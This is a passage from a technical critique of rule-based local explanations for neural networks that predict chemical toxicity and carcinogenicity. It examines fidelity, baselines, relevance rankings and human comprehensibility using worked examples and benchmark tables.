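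LIME generates its neighbours, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues take theirs from the training set. They want explanations to rest only on data that the network learned from, which they consider important in biology. They also point out that a generated neighbour might not be a real molecule. Suppose one feature is "has a ring" and another is "has a six-membered ring". Switching features off at random, as LIME does with words, will sooner or later produce a vector in which the first is false and the second is true. No molecule fits that description, so the network's output for it is little evidence about chemistry.

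Using real examples also removes a source of randomness, because a compound's neighbours are always the same when the training set and features are fixed. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's sampling as one source of uncertainty in its explanations, since a different sample can produce a different surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise because copies far from the original example carry little weight.

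The disadvantage is that each compound has few neighbours. A compound in Canc330 has about three within distance 5, while LIME used 15,000 samples per explanation in its tests on product reviews. The distance is also hard to interpret chemically. Removing one ring from a molecule changes every feature that depends on that ring, so a distance of 5 may reflect one chemical change or several.

### The search for a rule

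The search for a rule that explains the prediction for a has four steps:

1. Compute the feature vector of a and list its active features.
2. Find the training examples in the neighbourhood of a and divide them into E⁺ and E⁻ according to the network's predictions.
3. Search the subsets of the active features, treating each subset as the conditions of a rule.
4. Return the five rules with the highest fidelity.

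The subsets form a *lattice*, ordered by inclusion from single features up to the complete list. A full search is infeasible with hundreds of active features, so Srinivasan and colleagues use a *beam search*, which keeps only the best few candidates at each stage and extends those. For example, 397 active features give 78,606 possible pairs, but extending only the five best single features by one more condition requires at most 1,980 tests.

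A beam search can miss a good combination if its parts look poor separately, as "short" and "closed" did in the Aleph example.

An example shows what scores well under the formula. Let F1 to F5 be the features "has a short car", "has a closed car", "has a long car", "has a car with a triangular load" and "has a car with three wheels". Train a has three neighbours, each differing from it in the value of one feature.

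| Train | F1 short | F2 closed | F3 long | F4 triangular load | F5 three wheels | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | East |
| n1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | East |
| n2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | West |
| n3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | West |

The active features of a are F1, F2 and F3, so there are seven candidate rules for East. A perfect rule would cover n1 and neither of the other neighbours.

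| Conditions for East | Neighbours covered | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | n1, n2, n3 | 1/3 |
| F2 | n1, n3 | 2/3 |
| F3 | n2, n3 | 0 |
| F1, F2 | n1, n3 | 2/3 |
| F1, F3 | n2, n3 | 0 |
| F2, F3 | n3 | 1/3 |
| F1, F2, F3 | n3 | 1/3 |

All seven rules entail that a is eastbound, so all seven are logical explanations, but they differ in fidelity. "East if F3" is wrong about every neighbour, and the complete list of active features is wrong about two of the three. Two rules share the best score, 2/3. The longer one adds F1, which is true of every train in the table and so makes no difference. Choosing rules by fidelity therefore removes many irrelevant conditions, but a condition that is true of the whole neighbourhood can survive.

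The search also picks the rule using the same neighbours that determine its fidelity. High fidelity therefore shows that the rule fits those neighbours, but not how well it would predict the network's output for a similar example that the search didn't use.

### Why no rule may be perfect

None of the seven rules has a fidelity of 1, and a better search would not help. Write A(x) for the set of active features of x. A rule whose conditions are the set S covers x exactly when S ⊆ A(x), and the search considers only sets with S ⊆ A(a). Now suppose a neighbour n has every active feature of a, and perhaps some others, so that A(a) ⊆ A(n). Then

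S ⊆ A(a) ⊆ A(n)

and every candidate rule covers n. If the network assigns n to a different class, every candidate is wrong about it. With m such neighbours out of N, no rule can have a fidelity above 1 − m/N. In the example n3 is such a neighbour, so the limit is 2/3, which "East if F2" reaches.

Definite clauses have no negation, so the rules cannot include the condition "F4 is false". The network can use this condition because it can give F4 a negative weight. A network that predicts East whenever F2 is true and F4 is false would produce all four predictions in the table.

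LIME's text sampling would hide this problem. It only removes words from a document, so it would never produce a neighbour like n3, which has something that instance a lacks. A surrogate fitted to these samples could match all of them without showing that the prediction depends on the absence of F4.

A single rule also cannot express "or". Suppose the neighbours of a were instead (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), both East, and (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), West. The two rules "East if F2" and "East if F3" would together match all the predictions. A single rule that covers both eastbound neighbours can use only F1, the one feature they share with each other and with a, so it would also cover the westbound train.

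A perfect single rule therefore exists only if at least one feature is true of both a and every neighbour in E⁺, and no neighbour in E⁻ has all such features. Both conditions are quick to check. Srinivasan and colleagues do not derive them, but they warn that a single rule consistent with the whole neighbourhood may not exist.

ILP itself does not require rules without negation. Shakerin and Gupta (2018), in *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME*, use *negation as failure*, in which "not p" holds whenever p cannot be derived. Their algorithm learns a default rule, then swaps the remaining positive and negative examples and learns the exceptions in the same way. Given two birds that fly, a penguin and a cat, it produces

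`fly(X) ← bird(X), not ab0(X)`
`ab0(X) ← penguin(X)`

where `ab0` stands for "abnormal". Shakerin and Gupta wanted to explain ensembles of decision trees, but rules of this form would also solve the example with the trains:

`eastbound(T) ← F2(T), not ab0(T)`
`ab0(T) ← F4(T)`

These cover n1 and exclude n2 and n3, so their fidelity is 1.

Background knowledge can sometimes make up for the missing negation. The carcinogenesis data includes negative laboratory test results as facts, so a definite clause can require a negative result. It cannot require the absence of a ring unless someone has defined a predicate for that.

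The 2019 rules also cannot require two features to be true of the same object. Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* that these rules can only join features with "and". The network's hidden units cannot require a shared object either, so this limitation matters less for explaining the network than the lack of negation does.

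### Grouping the conditions

The five-condition rule for the carcinogenesis compound has a fidelity of 1. Written out, it is

`carcinogenic(X) ← F537(X), F1196(X), F610(X), F611(X), F1657(X)`

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F537 | has a hydrogen atom of type 3 with a partial charge of at least 0.115 |
| F1196 | has a carbon atom of type 22 with a partial charge of at least −0.111 |
| F610 | has a non-aromatic six-membered ring that includes an atom other than carbon, and a positive Ames test |
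| F611 | has a negative *Salmonella* test and a positive mouse lymphoma test |
| F1657 | has a negative test for chromosome aberrations, a positive mouse lymphoma test and a positive test for sister chromatid exchange |

Srinivasan and colleagues call a single rule of this kind an *unstructured explanation*. A *structured explanation* groups the conditions under new names, which they call *invented features*:

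`carcinogenic(X) ← G1(X), G2(X)`
`G1(X) ← F611(X), F1657(X)`
`G2(X) ← F537(X), F1196(X), F610(X)`

G1 contains only laboratory results, and G2 contains the Ames test and everything about the molecule's structure. *Folding* replaces a group of conditions with an invented feature, and *unfolding* replaces an invented feature with its definition. Unfolding G1 and G2 gives back the original rule.

Grouping leaves fidelity unchanged. A compound satisfies both G1 and G2 exactly when it satisfies all five original conditions, just as (p and q) and r is the same as p and (q and r). Both versions therefore cover the same neighbours. Srinivasan and colleagues prove this using the *minimal model* of a logic program, the smallest set of facts that makes all its clauses true. Folding adds facts about G1 and G2 to the minimal model but doesn't change which examples belong to which class.

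The proof requires each invented feature to have only one definition. If G1 were also defined by `G1(X) ← F610(X)`, the rule would cover compounds that satisfy G2 but have neither of the required combinations of test results. The proof also requires that the groups share no variable except the example itself, which is already true of complete relational features.

Because of this result, the search can first find the unstructured rules with the highest fidelity and then look for ways to group their conditions. In their experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues considered only divisions into two groups, of which there are 15 for a rule with five conditions. Grouping can make a long rule easier to read and improve its position in a relevance ordering.

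### Whether entailing a prediction explains it

A rule may entail the network's output for a and agree with the network on every neighbour without describing how the network reached that output. Entailment and fidelity compare the rule only with the network's predictions for a and its neighbours. Two networks that agree on those few examples will receive the same explanations, even if they rely on different inputs.

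If F5 had the same value as F2 for all four trains in the example, "East if F5" would have the same fidelity as "East if F2", even if F5 had no effect on the network's predictions. Coincidences like this are likely when a neighbourhood contains three compounds and the network has thousands of inputs.

The rule's generality is also a problem. Hempel required the laws in an explanation to be true, but "East if F2" applies to every train with a closed car, and the network contradicts it at n3, only one position away from a. Srinivasan and colleagues intend the rule to hold only locally, but entailment has no such restriction. The rule is more accurately treated as a summary of how the network classifies a few similar examples. A chemist can still use this summary to judge what the network would probably predict for a closely related compound, but it is weaker support for a claim about why the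 network made its prediction.

Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly account for causality. They suggest that relevance may help indirectly, since explanations that are not causal should have low relevance. But an expert's ordering reflects what matters in chemistry, which can differ from what the network uses. Suppose a network relies on an irrelevant feature, and a relevant one happens to have the same values throughout the neighbourhood. Explanations based on either feature have equal fidelity, so the ordering selects the one with the relevant feature and hides the flaw. LIME was useful on the messages about religion because it exposed a flaw of this kind.

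To find out which inputs a prediction depends on, an experimenter has to change them and see whether the prediction changes. Srinivasan and colleagues agree that causal explanations would need such counterfactual queries, but they question how reliable a deep relational machine's predictions would be on altered inputs, which could be very different from its training data. They use real molecules as neighbours to keep the inputs similar to that data, but real molecules rarely differ in only the feature being tested.

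LIME alters the inputs, and Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether it identifies the ones a model uses. They trained logistic regression models and decision trees that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words in reviews of books and DVDs. Srinivasan and colleagues did not run a comparable test of their rules.

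The 2022 paper includes a test closer to that one, for a different kind of surrogate. Srinivasan and colleagues distinguish *predictive fidelity*, agreement with a model's outputs, from *explanatory fidelity*, agreement with its reasons. They measured both on tasks where the correct rules are known. One task was recognising illegal positions in a chess endgame with two kings and a rook. The surrogate's predictions matched the model's on all 10,000 test positions, but its explanatory fidelity was only 0.9. Picking at random from the reasons the surrogate offered scored 0.7.

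Srinivasan and colleagues found 19 kinds of faulty explanation. Many required two pieces to be on the same rank or file when they should have required adjacent ones. This is partly because the background knowledge defines a rank as adjacent to itself. Other explanations were too specific, and some were wrong, even though the surrogate had classified every position correctly.

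## How closely the rules match the networks on benchmarks

Srinivasan and colleagues measured the fidelity of their rules on the seven biochemical data sets, using the same ten-fold splits as for accuracy. In each round, they trained a new network, took the neighbours of each test example from the training set, and searched for rules with distance limits of 5 and 10 features.

| Data set | Fidelity, limit 5 | Fidelity, limit 10 | Neighbours, limit 5 | Neighbours, limit 10 | Conditions, limit 5 | Conditions, limit 10 |
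|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mut188 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Canc330 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 3 | 27 | 1 | 3 |
| DssTox | 0.87 | 0.85 | 19 | 83 | 3 | 4 |
| Amine | 0.98 | 0.97 | 9 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Choline | 0.89 | 0.83 | 14 | 53 | 2 | 3 |
| Scop | 0.89 | 0.86 | 8 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Toxic | 0.94 | 0.90 | 12 | 42 | 2 | 3 |

All the figures are averages, and those for fidelity have standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.03. The rules are short, considering that one example can have hundreds of active features. The five-condition rule for the carcinogenesis compound is longer than most.

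Fidelity is lower at limit 10 on every data set. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that a small neighbourhood places few constraints on a rule, so the best rule is shorter and fits better. Differences between data sets partly follow the same pattern. At limit 5, Canc330 and Mut188 have the fewest neighbours and the highest fidelity, while DssTox has the most neighbours and the lowest fidelity.

The meaning of a fidelity score also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. A Canc330 compound has about three neighbours at limit 5, so one mistake lowers its score by about a third. An average of 0.99 therefore means that the rules are perfect for roughly 97 compounds in every 100. On Choline at limit 10, where a compound has about 53 neighbours, an average of 0.83 means that a typical rule disagrees with the network on about nine of them.

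The same limit also allows a larger share of the inputs to differ on some data sets than on others. The DssTox network has about 200 inputs, so 5 differences amount to 2.5% of the vector. For Mut188, with about 7,100 inputs, they amount to 0.07%. This may be one reason DssTox has such large neighbourhoods.

### High fidelity to an inaccurate network

The rules for the Canc330 network had a fidelity of 0.99, even though the network classified only 68% of the test compounds correctly. Fidelity measures how often the rules agree with the network's predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct.

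Srinivasan and colleagues describe the Canc330 data as noisier than the other datasets. Noise makes it hard to learn which compounds cause cancer, but the trained network still gives a definite answer for every input, and a local rule has to match only a few of those answers. The DssTox network was about as accurate as the Canc330 network, at 70%, but its rules had the lowest fidelity at limit 5. So a network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well local rules will match it.

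The accuracy of the Canc330 rules cannot be calculated from the network's accuracy and the rules' fidelity, because the accuracy was measured on test compounds and the fidelity on training compounds. If both had been measured on the same compounds, the rules' accuracy would have to be between 67% and 69%.

The network may also behave differently on the two groups. The first hidden layer of the Canc330 network has about 32,400 weights (5,400 × 6), and each round trains on only 297 compounds. A network that large could memorise many of the training labels. If it did, a rule that matches it on training neighbours would mostly match memorised labels, and would be weaker evidence of how the network classifies new compounds. Srinivasan and colleagues did not report accuracy on the training set, so it is unclear how much this matters.

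### Selecting and scoring a rule on the same neighbours

Srinivasan and colleagues almost certainly calculate fidelity on the same neighbours that guided the search. They do not describe the final counting step, but their published procedure includes no separate set of neighbours for scoring, and they describe their results as fidelity "assessed over the neighbourhood of a test instance". However, elsewhere they define fidelity as the probability that a rule agrees with the network on a randomly drawn example, which would suggest a test on new data.

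Cross-validation does not solve this problem. It holds out the example whose prediction needs explaining, but every candidate rule is constructed to agree with the network on that example, so scoring the rules on held-out examples alone would have given a fidelity of exactly 1 on every data set. The published figures are lower, so they must come from the neighbours.

A small case shows how much this can inflate the result. Suppose the network predicts East for train a, which has three neighbours:

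| Train | F1: short car | F2: closed car | F3: long car | F4: triangular load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| n3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the first three features is missing from exactly one neighbour. If the network predicts West for n1 only, "East if F1" is a perfect rule. If it predicts West for n1 and n3, "East if F1 and F3" is perfect. If it predicts East for all three, "East if F4" is perfect. A perfect rule exists for each of the eight possible combinations of predictions, so one would exist even if the predictions were random. A fidelity of 1 here would therefore be no evidence that the rule had captured anything about the network.

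Neighbourhoods in which every prediction is the same are even easier to match. For example, a neighbour within distance 5 of the Canc330 compound with 397 active features can lack at most five of those features. Three neighbours can therefore lack at most 15 between them, so the compound shares at least 382 features with all three. If the network gives all four compounds the same class, each of those shared features gives a one-condition rule with a fidelity of 1.

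Real neighbourhoods are often harder to fit with a rule than the one in the table. Two neighbours may lack the same features, or a neighbour may have every active feature of the example, in which case no rule without negation can exclude it. The problem should also be less severe in larger neighbourhoods, because a rule with two or three conditions is unlikely to match the network on 40 or 50 neighbours by luck. The results at limit 10 are therefore better evidence than those at limit 5, even though their fidelity is lower.

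*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) recommends scoring a local surrogate on data not used to fit it. In one experiment, Burger fitted each surrogate to 3,000 generated points and tested it on another 4,500. The results showed that an average over a neighbourhood can hide errors close to the example being explained. The surrogates' mean squared disagreement with the model was 0.109 in the innermost region but 0.054 overall, because that region held only 4.3% of the test points and so had little effect on the average.

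The rules found at limit 10 could have a similar weakness. Only about three of a Canc330 compound's 27 neighbours lie within distance 5, so almost 90% of the score depends on compounds between 6 and 10 positions away. Srinivasan and colleagues did not break the scores down by distance.

Testing the rules on new neighbours takes the most data in the smallest neighbourhoods, where a separate test would be most useful. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, proved that the amount of data needed to check a set of local explanations is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the regions they cover. For example, a region containing 1% of the data yields about one usable example in every hundred. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) adds theoretical support for their result.

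On Canc330, however, the existing data would have allowed some checking. Each test part has 33 compounds, so when one is being explained, the other 32 could serve as new neighbours. At limit 5, about 1% of them would qualify, which gives at most about 100 comparisons over the whole experiment. At limit 10, about 9% would qualify, giving around 900. No single rule would be tested thoroughly, but the average would be informative. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also mention that rough estimates from many regions could be combined. Another advantage of using the test compounds is that the network had not trained on them.

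Generating artificial neighbours would provide more data but could include impossible examples. Burger added random noise to census records and found that 73% of the results broke a basic constraint, usually by having a negative capital gain or loss. Resampling real records produced no violations. The risk depends on the data and the generator, since LIME's own sampler broke the constraints only 0.2% of the time on a different selection of census variables.

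### Comparison with the majority class

If nearly all the neighbours belonged to one class, a surrogate could achieve high fidelity by always predicting that class. Srinivasan and colleagues address this objection in the 2019 version of their paper, which adds a table of class ratios to the 2018 version. They argue that the neighbourhoods contain a mixture of classes, so high fidelity does not come "by default". They also say that a difference in one feature can mean the presence or absence of a whole relational structure, so five differences can be a substantial change.

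If the neighbours really are as different from the example as the second argument claims, matching the network on them is more impressive. But the rule is then a less local explanation, and each neighbour is more likely to lack some feature that a rule can use to exclude it, as in the example with the three trains.

The first argument depends on the class ratios, which are hard to interpret. The column heading, "Pos-to-Neg Ratio", should mean positives divided by negatives, but the numbers make more sense as the share of positives among all neighbours. On Mut188 the ratio at limit 10 is 0.61. As a share, that is close to the 66.5% of compounds in the full data set that are highly mutagenic. As positives divided by negatives, it would mean that only 38% of the neighbours are positive. Srinivasan and colleagues also say that the classes become less skewed as the neighbourhood grows. This holds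 for five data sets if the ratio is a share, but for none if it is positives divided by negatives.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not compare their rules with a majority-class baseline, which always predicts the more common class, but we can estimate it roughly from the ratios. If the ratio r is the share of positives, the baseline agrees with the network on a proportion max(r, 1 − r) of the neighbours. If r is positives divided by negatives, and is below 1, the proportion is 1/(1 + r). For DssTox at limit 10, r is 0.13, so the baseline is 0.87 under the first definition and 0.88 under the second. The table gives both estimates for every data set, in that order.

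| Data set | Ratio, limit 5 | Majority class | Rules | Ratio, limit 10 | Majority class | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mut188 | 0.77 | 0.77 or 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.61 or 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Canc330 | 0.63 | 0.63 or 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.54 or 0.68 | 0.92 |
| DssTox | 0.21 | 0.79 or 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.87 or 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Amine | 0.58 | 0.58 or 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 or 0.67 | 0.97 |
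| Choline | 0.58 | 0.58 or 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.51 or 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Scop | 0.54 | 0.54 or 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.52 or 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Toxic | 0.43 | 0.57 or 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.67 or 0.75 | 0.90 |

On DssTox at limit 10, the rules agree with the network no more often than a constant answer would. At limit 5, they beat the constant answer by four to eight points. On the other six data sets, they beat it by at least 15 points at both limits, whichever reading is correct.

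Those larger leads may be partly overstated, because the baselines are estimated from averages across neighbourhoods. Suppose half the neighbourhoods in a data set contain only positives and the other half only negatives. The average share of positives is 0.5, which gives an estimated baseline of 0.5, but predicting the majority class of each neighbourhood would be right every time. Averaging the shares first can lower the estimate but never raise it, so the true baselines are at least as high as those in the table, provided that the ratios count the network's predictions and not the true labels. Srinivasan and colleagues do not specify which they counted.

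This matters most for small neighbourhoods. Three Canc330 compounds can easily all have the same class, even if the classes are well mixed across the data set. If many neighbourhoods contained only one class, one would expect rules to average one condition, as they do, although a single feature can sometimes separate a mixed neighbourhood too. The average ratios therefore do not rule out the objection they were meant to answer.

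The comparison is a little unfair to the rules because a rule must give the network's prediction for the example it explains, even when most of the neighbourhood belongs to the opposite class. The rule then has to cover the example and exclude most of its neighbours, which is sometimes impossible without negation. This could be why the rules fall slightly behind on DssTox, even though the search maximises fidelity.

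Burger's "Target-Model Skill" puts such comparisons on a single scale. For predictions that are simply right or wrong, it reduces to

skill = 1 − (1 − fidelity) / (1 − fidelity of the baseline)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, and 0 means no improvement on the baseline. With the share reading at limit 10, the rules have a skill of about 0.94 on Amine, 0.65 on Choline and −0.15 on DssTox. Their fidelity is 0.83 on Choline and 0.85 on DssTox, so fidelity alone makes these two results look almost equivalent.

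Another remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each class. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, reports that Moradi and Samwald did this in 2021 for unbalanced data. A surrogate that always predicted "not toxic" would then have a fidelity of 1 on the compounds the network classifies as non-toxic and 0 on those it classifies as toxic. This would show whether the DssTox rules are useful for the rarer class.

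Srinivasan and colleagues included a majority-class baseline in their 2022 study. For each of ten cancer-screening data sets, they trained one surrogate to imitate a graph neural network across the whole data set, instead of finding a new rule for each prediction. The surrogates' fidelity averaged 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the baseline. They beat the baseline on eight data sets and did worse on two. On one of those two, the network had given nearly every compound the same class, so the baseline scored 1.00, while the surrogate scored 0.90.

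They also found that fidelity on one data set rose from 0.75 with one surrogate to 0.85 with three, but they counted a prediction as matched if any of the three agreed with the network. With two classes, this test is very lenient, because two surrogates that ignored their inputs and always made opposite predictions would score 1.00.

### Accuracy and comparisons with other surrogates

Srinivasan and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of their local rules against the true labels, and high fidelity to the network does not guarantee that accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) compared neural networks that predict numerical values with linear surrogates trained to imitate them. Some surrogates matched their network closely but missed the improvements that made it better than a simpler model. In several cases, they predicted the true values less well than a linear model trained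 directly on the data. Eshbaugh's surrogates covered all inputs, so the result does not directly apply to local rules, but a local rule could similarly match a network on most neighbours and miss the cases where the network performs best.

The experiments also did not test other surrogates on the same networks. LIME could have produced a weighted list of the same relational features for each prediction, and a small decision tree could have used the absence of a feature as well as its presence. Either might have matched the networks better, or matched them equally well with a simpler explanation. The results therefore do not show that ILP-style rules are better than the alternatives, even for networks whose inputs have logical definitions.

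It is also unclear what happened to examples without neighbours, for which fidelity is zero divided by zero. Compounds in Canc330 had only three neighbours on average, so some may well have had none. Leaving these out would restrict the results to compounds that resemble the training data, while counting them as perfect matches would raise the average fidelity.

For these reasons, the experiment does not estimate how much accuracy one would lose by replacing the network with rules. The loss is trivially zero on the example each local rule explains, because the rule repeats the network's prediction, but the search cannot begin without that prediction. To use the rules without the network, one would have to collect them, apply them to new compounds, and decide what to do when two rules disagree or none applies. Srinivasan and colleagues did not attempt this because they designed each rule to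 explain a single prediction. Accuracy loss is a more natural measure for methods that extract one set of rules from a whole network.

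## Choosing among equally faithful rules, and whether people understand them

Many rules tie on fidelity because a small neighbourhood allows few different scores. If a compound has three neighbours, a rule's fidelity can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A compound with 397 active features has 79,003 candidate rules with one or two conditions, so with three neighbours, at least 19,751 of them would have the same score.

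Srinivasan and colleagues break these ties by asking an expert which background predicates matter most for the task. A Bayesian method would combine each rule's fit with its prior probability, but nobody knows how to assign priors to rules about molecules. A common shortcut gives shorter rules a higher prior, but a short rule can still be about something irrelevant. An expert can rank predicates by relevance more easily than assign probabilities to rules.

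### From ranked predicates to ranked rules

Ross King of the University of Manchester, who had published on several of the data sets, provided the ranks. A higher number means greater relevance.

| Rank | Mut188 | Canc330 | Alzheimer's sets | DssTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | atoms and bonds | atoms and bonds | groups attached to the template | atoms and bonds |
| 2 | distances in three dimensions | functional groups and rings | size, polarity and similar properties | |
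| 3 | functional groups and rings | known warning signs of carcinogenicity | | |
| 4 | hydrophobicity and an electronic property (LUMO) | results of genetic tests | | |
| 5 | indicators that experts had identified | | | |

The relevance of a feature is an interval [l, h], where l and h are the lowest and highest ranks among the predicates in its definition. An ungrouped rule also has one interval, from the lowest rank in any of its features to the highest. A structured explanation groups the conditions under invented features, and each group has its own interval.

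One interval is at least as relevant as another if both its ends are at least as high:

[a, b] ≤ [c, d] if a ≤ c and b ≤ d

Some intervals, such as [1, 4] and [2, 3], are not comparable. For sets of intervals, S ≤ S′ if every interval in S has a counterpart in S′ that is at least as relevant.

Suppose that wheels and loads have rank 1 in the trains example, and being short or closed has rank 2. A rule classifies a train as eastbound if it has a short car, a closed car, a car with three wheels and a car with a triangular load. The rule's interval is [1, 2]. The table shows two ways to group its conditions.

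| Grouping | First group | Second group | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four conditions | | {[1, 2]} |
| A | short, closed | three wheels, triangular load | {[2, 2], [1, 1]} |
| B | closed, three wheels | short, triangular load | {[1, 2]} |

Grouping A raises the relevance because [2, 2] is at least as high as the original interval [1, 2], but no interval in the original rule is at least as high as [2, 2]. Grouping B mixes the ranks in both groups and leaves the relevance unchanged. This fits King's complaint about rules that "seem to mix apples and oranges together".

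Oddly, the ordering does not penalize a rule for including a group of low relevance. In Canc330, a rule that uses only genetic tests has relevance {[4, 4]}. If a rule adds several conditions about single atoms, its conditions can be grouped to give {[1, 4], [4, 4]}. The definition above makes these two sets equally relevant, though a chemist would probably disagree.

The final choice uses a *dictionary ordering*, which compares rules by fidelity first and uses relevance only to break ties, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match. Any difference in fidelity therefore outweighs any difference in relevance. For example, a rule about single atoms that matches the network on 45 of 53 neighbours beats a rule about a well-known toxic group that matches it on 44.

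### How often relevance changed the choice

Srinivasan and colleagues counted how often the relevance ordering affected which explanation they selected. These are the results for neighbourhoods within distance 5, with the number of ranks and the average number of neighbours for comparison.

| Data set | Ranks | Neighbours | Share of choices affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mut188 | 4 or 5 | 5 | 0.82 |
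| Canc330 | 4 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Amine | 2 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Choline | 2 | 14 | 0.27 |
| Scop | 2 | 8 | 0.27 |
| Toxic | 2 | 12 | 0.24 |
| DssTox | 1 | 19 | 0.00 |

They conjecture that relevance is more likely to affect the choice when there are more ranks. Their discussion gives four ranks for Mut188 and their appendix lists five, but the pattern holds with either number.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin. The zero for DssTox was inevitable, since a single rank cannot distinguish between any two rules. Among the other data sets, Mut188 and Canc330 have the most ranks but also the fewest neighbours, and small neighbourhoods produce more ties. Srinivasan and colleagues could have separated the effect of ranks from that of neighbourhood size by merging the four Canc330 ranks into two and counting again.

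Most of the effect came from choosing a different ungrouped rule. At distance 5, grouped rules made up 2% of the selected explanations on Canc330 and none on the other data sets. At distance 10, they made up 36% on Canc330, 4% on Mut188 and none on the rest. One reason is that a rule needs at least three conditions to be usefully divided into two groups, and many of the rules have fewer.

These figures measure how often the expert's ranking made a difference. Srinivasan and colleagues did not ask whether chemists found the selected rules better than the ones they replaced.

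### The carcinogenesis rule

The five-condition rule for the carcinogenesis compound illustrates the ordering. Two conditions describe single atoms and have the interval [1, 1]. The condition that combines a ring with a positive Ames test has [2, 4], and the two conditions that contain only laboratory results have [4, 4]. The ungrouped rule therefore has [1, 4].

Of the 15 ways to divide five conditions into two groups, seven raise the relevance, because they leave one group without either atom condition. Three of the seven, which separate out one or both of the purely laboratory conditions, tie for the best result, {[1, 4], [4, 4]}. Srinivasan and colleagues list all three, so the explanation is not unique even after the tie-break.

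They also report that the expert correctly identified the compound's class when shown the explanation. The test involved only one expert and one compound, and with two classes a guess would be right half the time. Srinivasan and colleagues picked the example because it illustrated several interesting points, so it may not be typical.

Even a long run of correct answers would be hard to interpret. The rule includes several positive tests for genetic damage, and from those alone an expert could infer that the compound probably causes cancer. The network was right about this compound, so an expert who ignored the rule's logic and relied on chemistry would have given the same answer. Compounds that the network misclassifies would make a better test, because the expert would have to follow the rule against their own judgement.

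### Plausible rules and hidden flaws

The relevance ordering can hide a flaw in the network when an irrelevant feature and a relevant one coincide throughout a neighbourhood. For example, if the network relied on a quirk in how the data set records hydrogen atoms, the tie-break might select a rule about a genetic test instead. A chemist would see a reason they already accepted and might trust the network more.

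The ranks make this worse because, in Mut188 and Canc330, the top ranks go to indicators and tests that experts already associated with the true labels. The tie-break therefore favours rules that would predict mutagenicity or cancer well, whether or not the network uses them.

Fidelity comes first, so if the rule about the quirk matches the network on even one more neighbour, it is chosen regardless of its rank. This is a safeguard in large neighbourhoods, where an irrelevant feature and a relevant one are unlikely to coincide in every neighbour.

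But the reply fails when two rules agree with the network equally often, because fidelity then can't prevent a misleading choice between them. Relevance influences the choice only in these ties, and on Mut188 and Canc330 the ordering affected about four choices in five.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A chemist looking for a hypothesis to test in the laboratory may reasonably want the most plausible of the tied rules. Someone checking the network for flaws would do better to see the least plausible one first, and then find compounds on which the two rules disagree. The search already returns five rules, so showing the tied ones with their ranks would be easy.

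### From readable to understood

A rule is readable if people can follow its wording, relevant if its predicates matter to the task, and understood if people can use it correctly. The carcinogenesis rule is readable, and part of it is highly relevant. But it requires a positive Ames test and a negative *Salmonella* test, which seems contradictory because the Ames test uses *Salmonella* bacteria. Readers need to know how the data set records its tests to make sense of this.

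Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be readable but still incomprehensible, and that they did not test comprehension. They suggest asking an expert to rate grouped and ungrouped rules. These ratings would show which rules the expert feels they understand, which may differ from the rules they can apply.

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues offer a more objective measure, modelled on school reading tests. They define a logic program's comprehensibility as how accurately, on average, people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly.

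In April 2016 they tested 78 cognitive science students in Osnabrück, all of whom had taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog. Each student saw a family tree and four programs, which defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor" under the meaningless name `p`. One version of "grandparent" consisted of the rule

`p(X, Y) ← p1(X, Z), p1(Z, Y)`

and two more rules, which made the invented predicate `p1` true of any father and his child and of any mother and her child. So `p1` means "parent". Without it the definition needs four rules, and "great-grandparent" needs eight instead of three. Some students saw the words `father` and `mother`, while others saw `q1` and `q2`. The students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether `p(bill, bob)` is true, and suggested a name for it.

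Students who recognised the concept did much better. On "ancestor", the 32 who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, and the 39 who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. However, asking students to think of a name before answering did not generally help, so naming a program correctly may be more a sign of understanding it than a cause.

The invented predicate did not help in general either. The clearest hint of a benefit was for "great-grandparent", the program it shortened most, and only among students who saw meaningless names and had to name the program last. That effect was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.09).

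This only weakly supports grouping the conditions of a local rule. The predicate `p1` shortens a program by replacing repeated material. In a structured explanation, each invented feature appears only once, so the grouped version is longer than the original, and its groups have names like G1 that mean nothing to a chemist.

### Learning from a machine's rules

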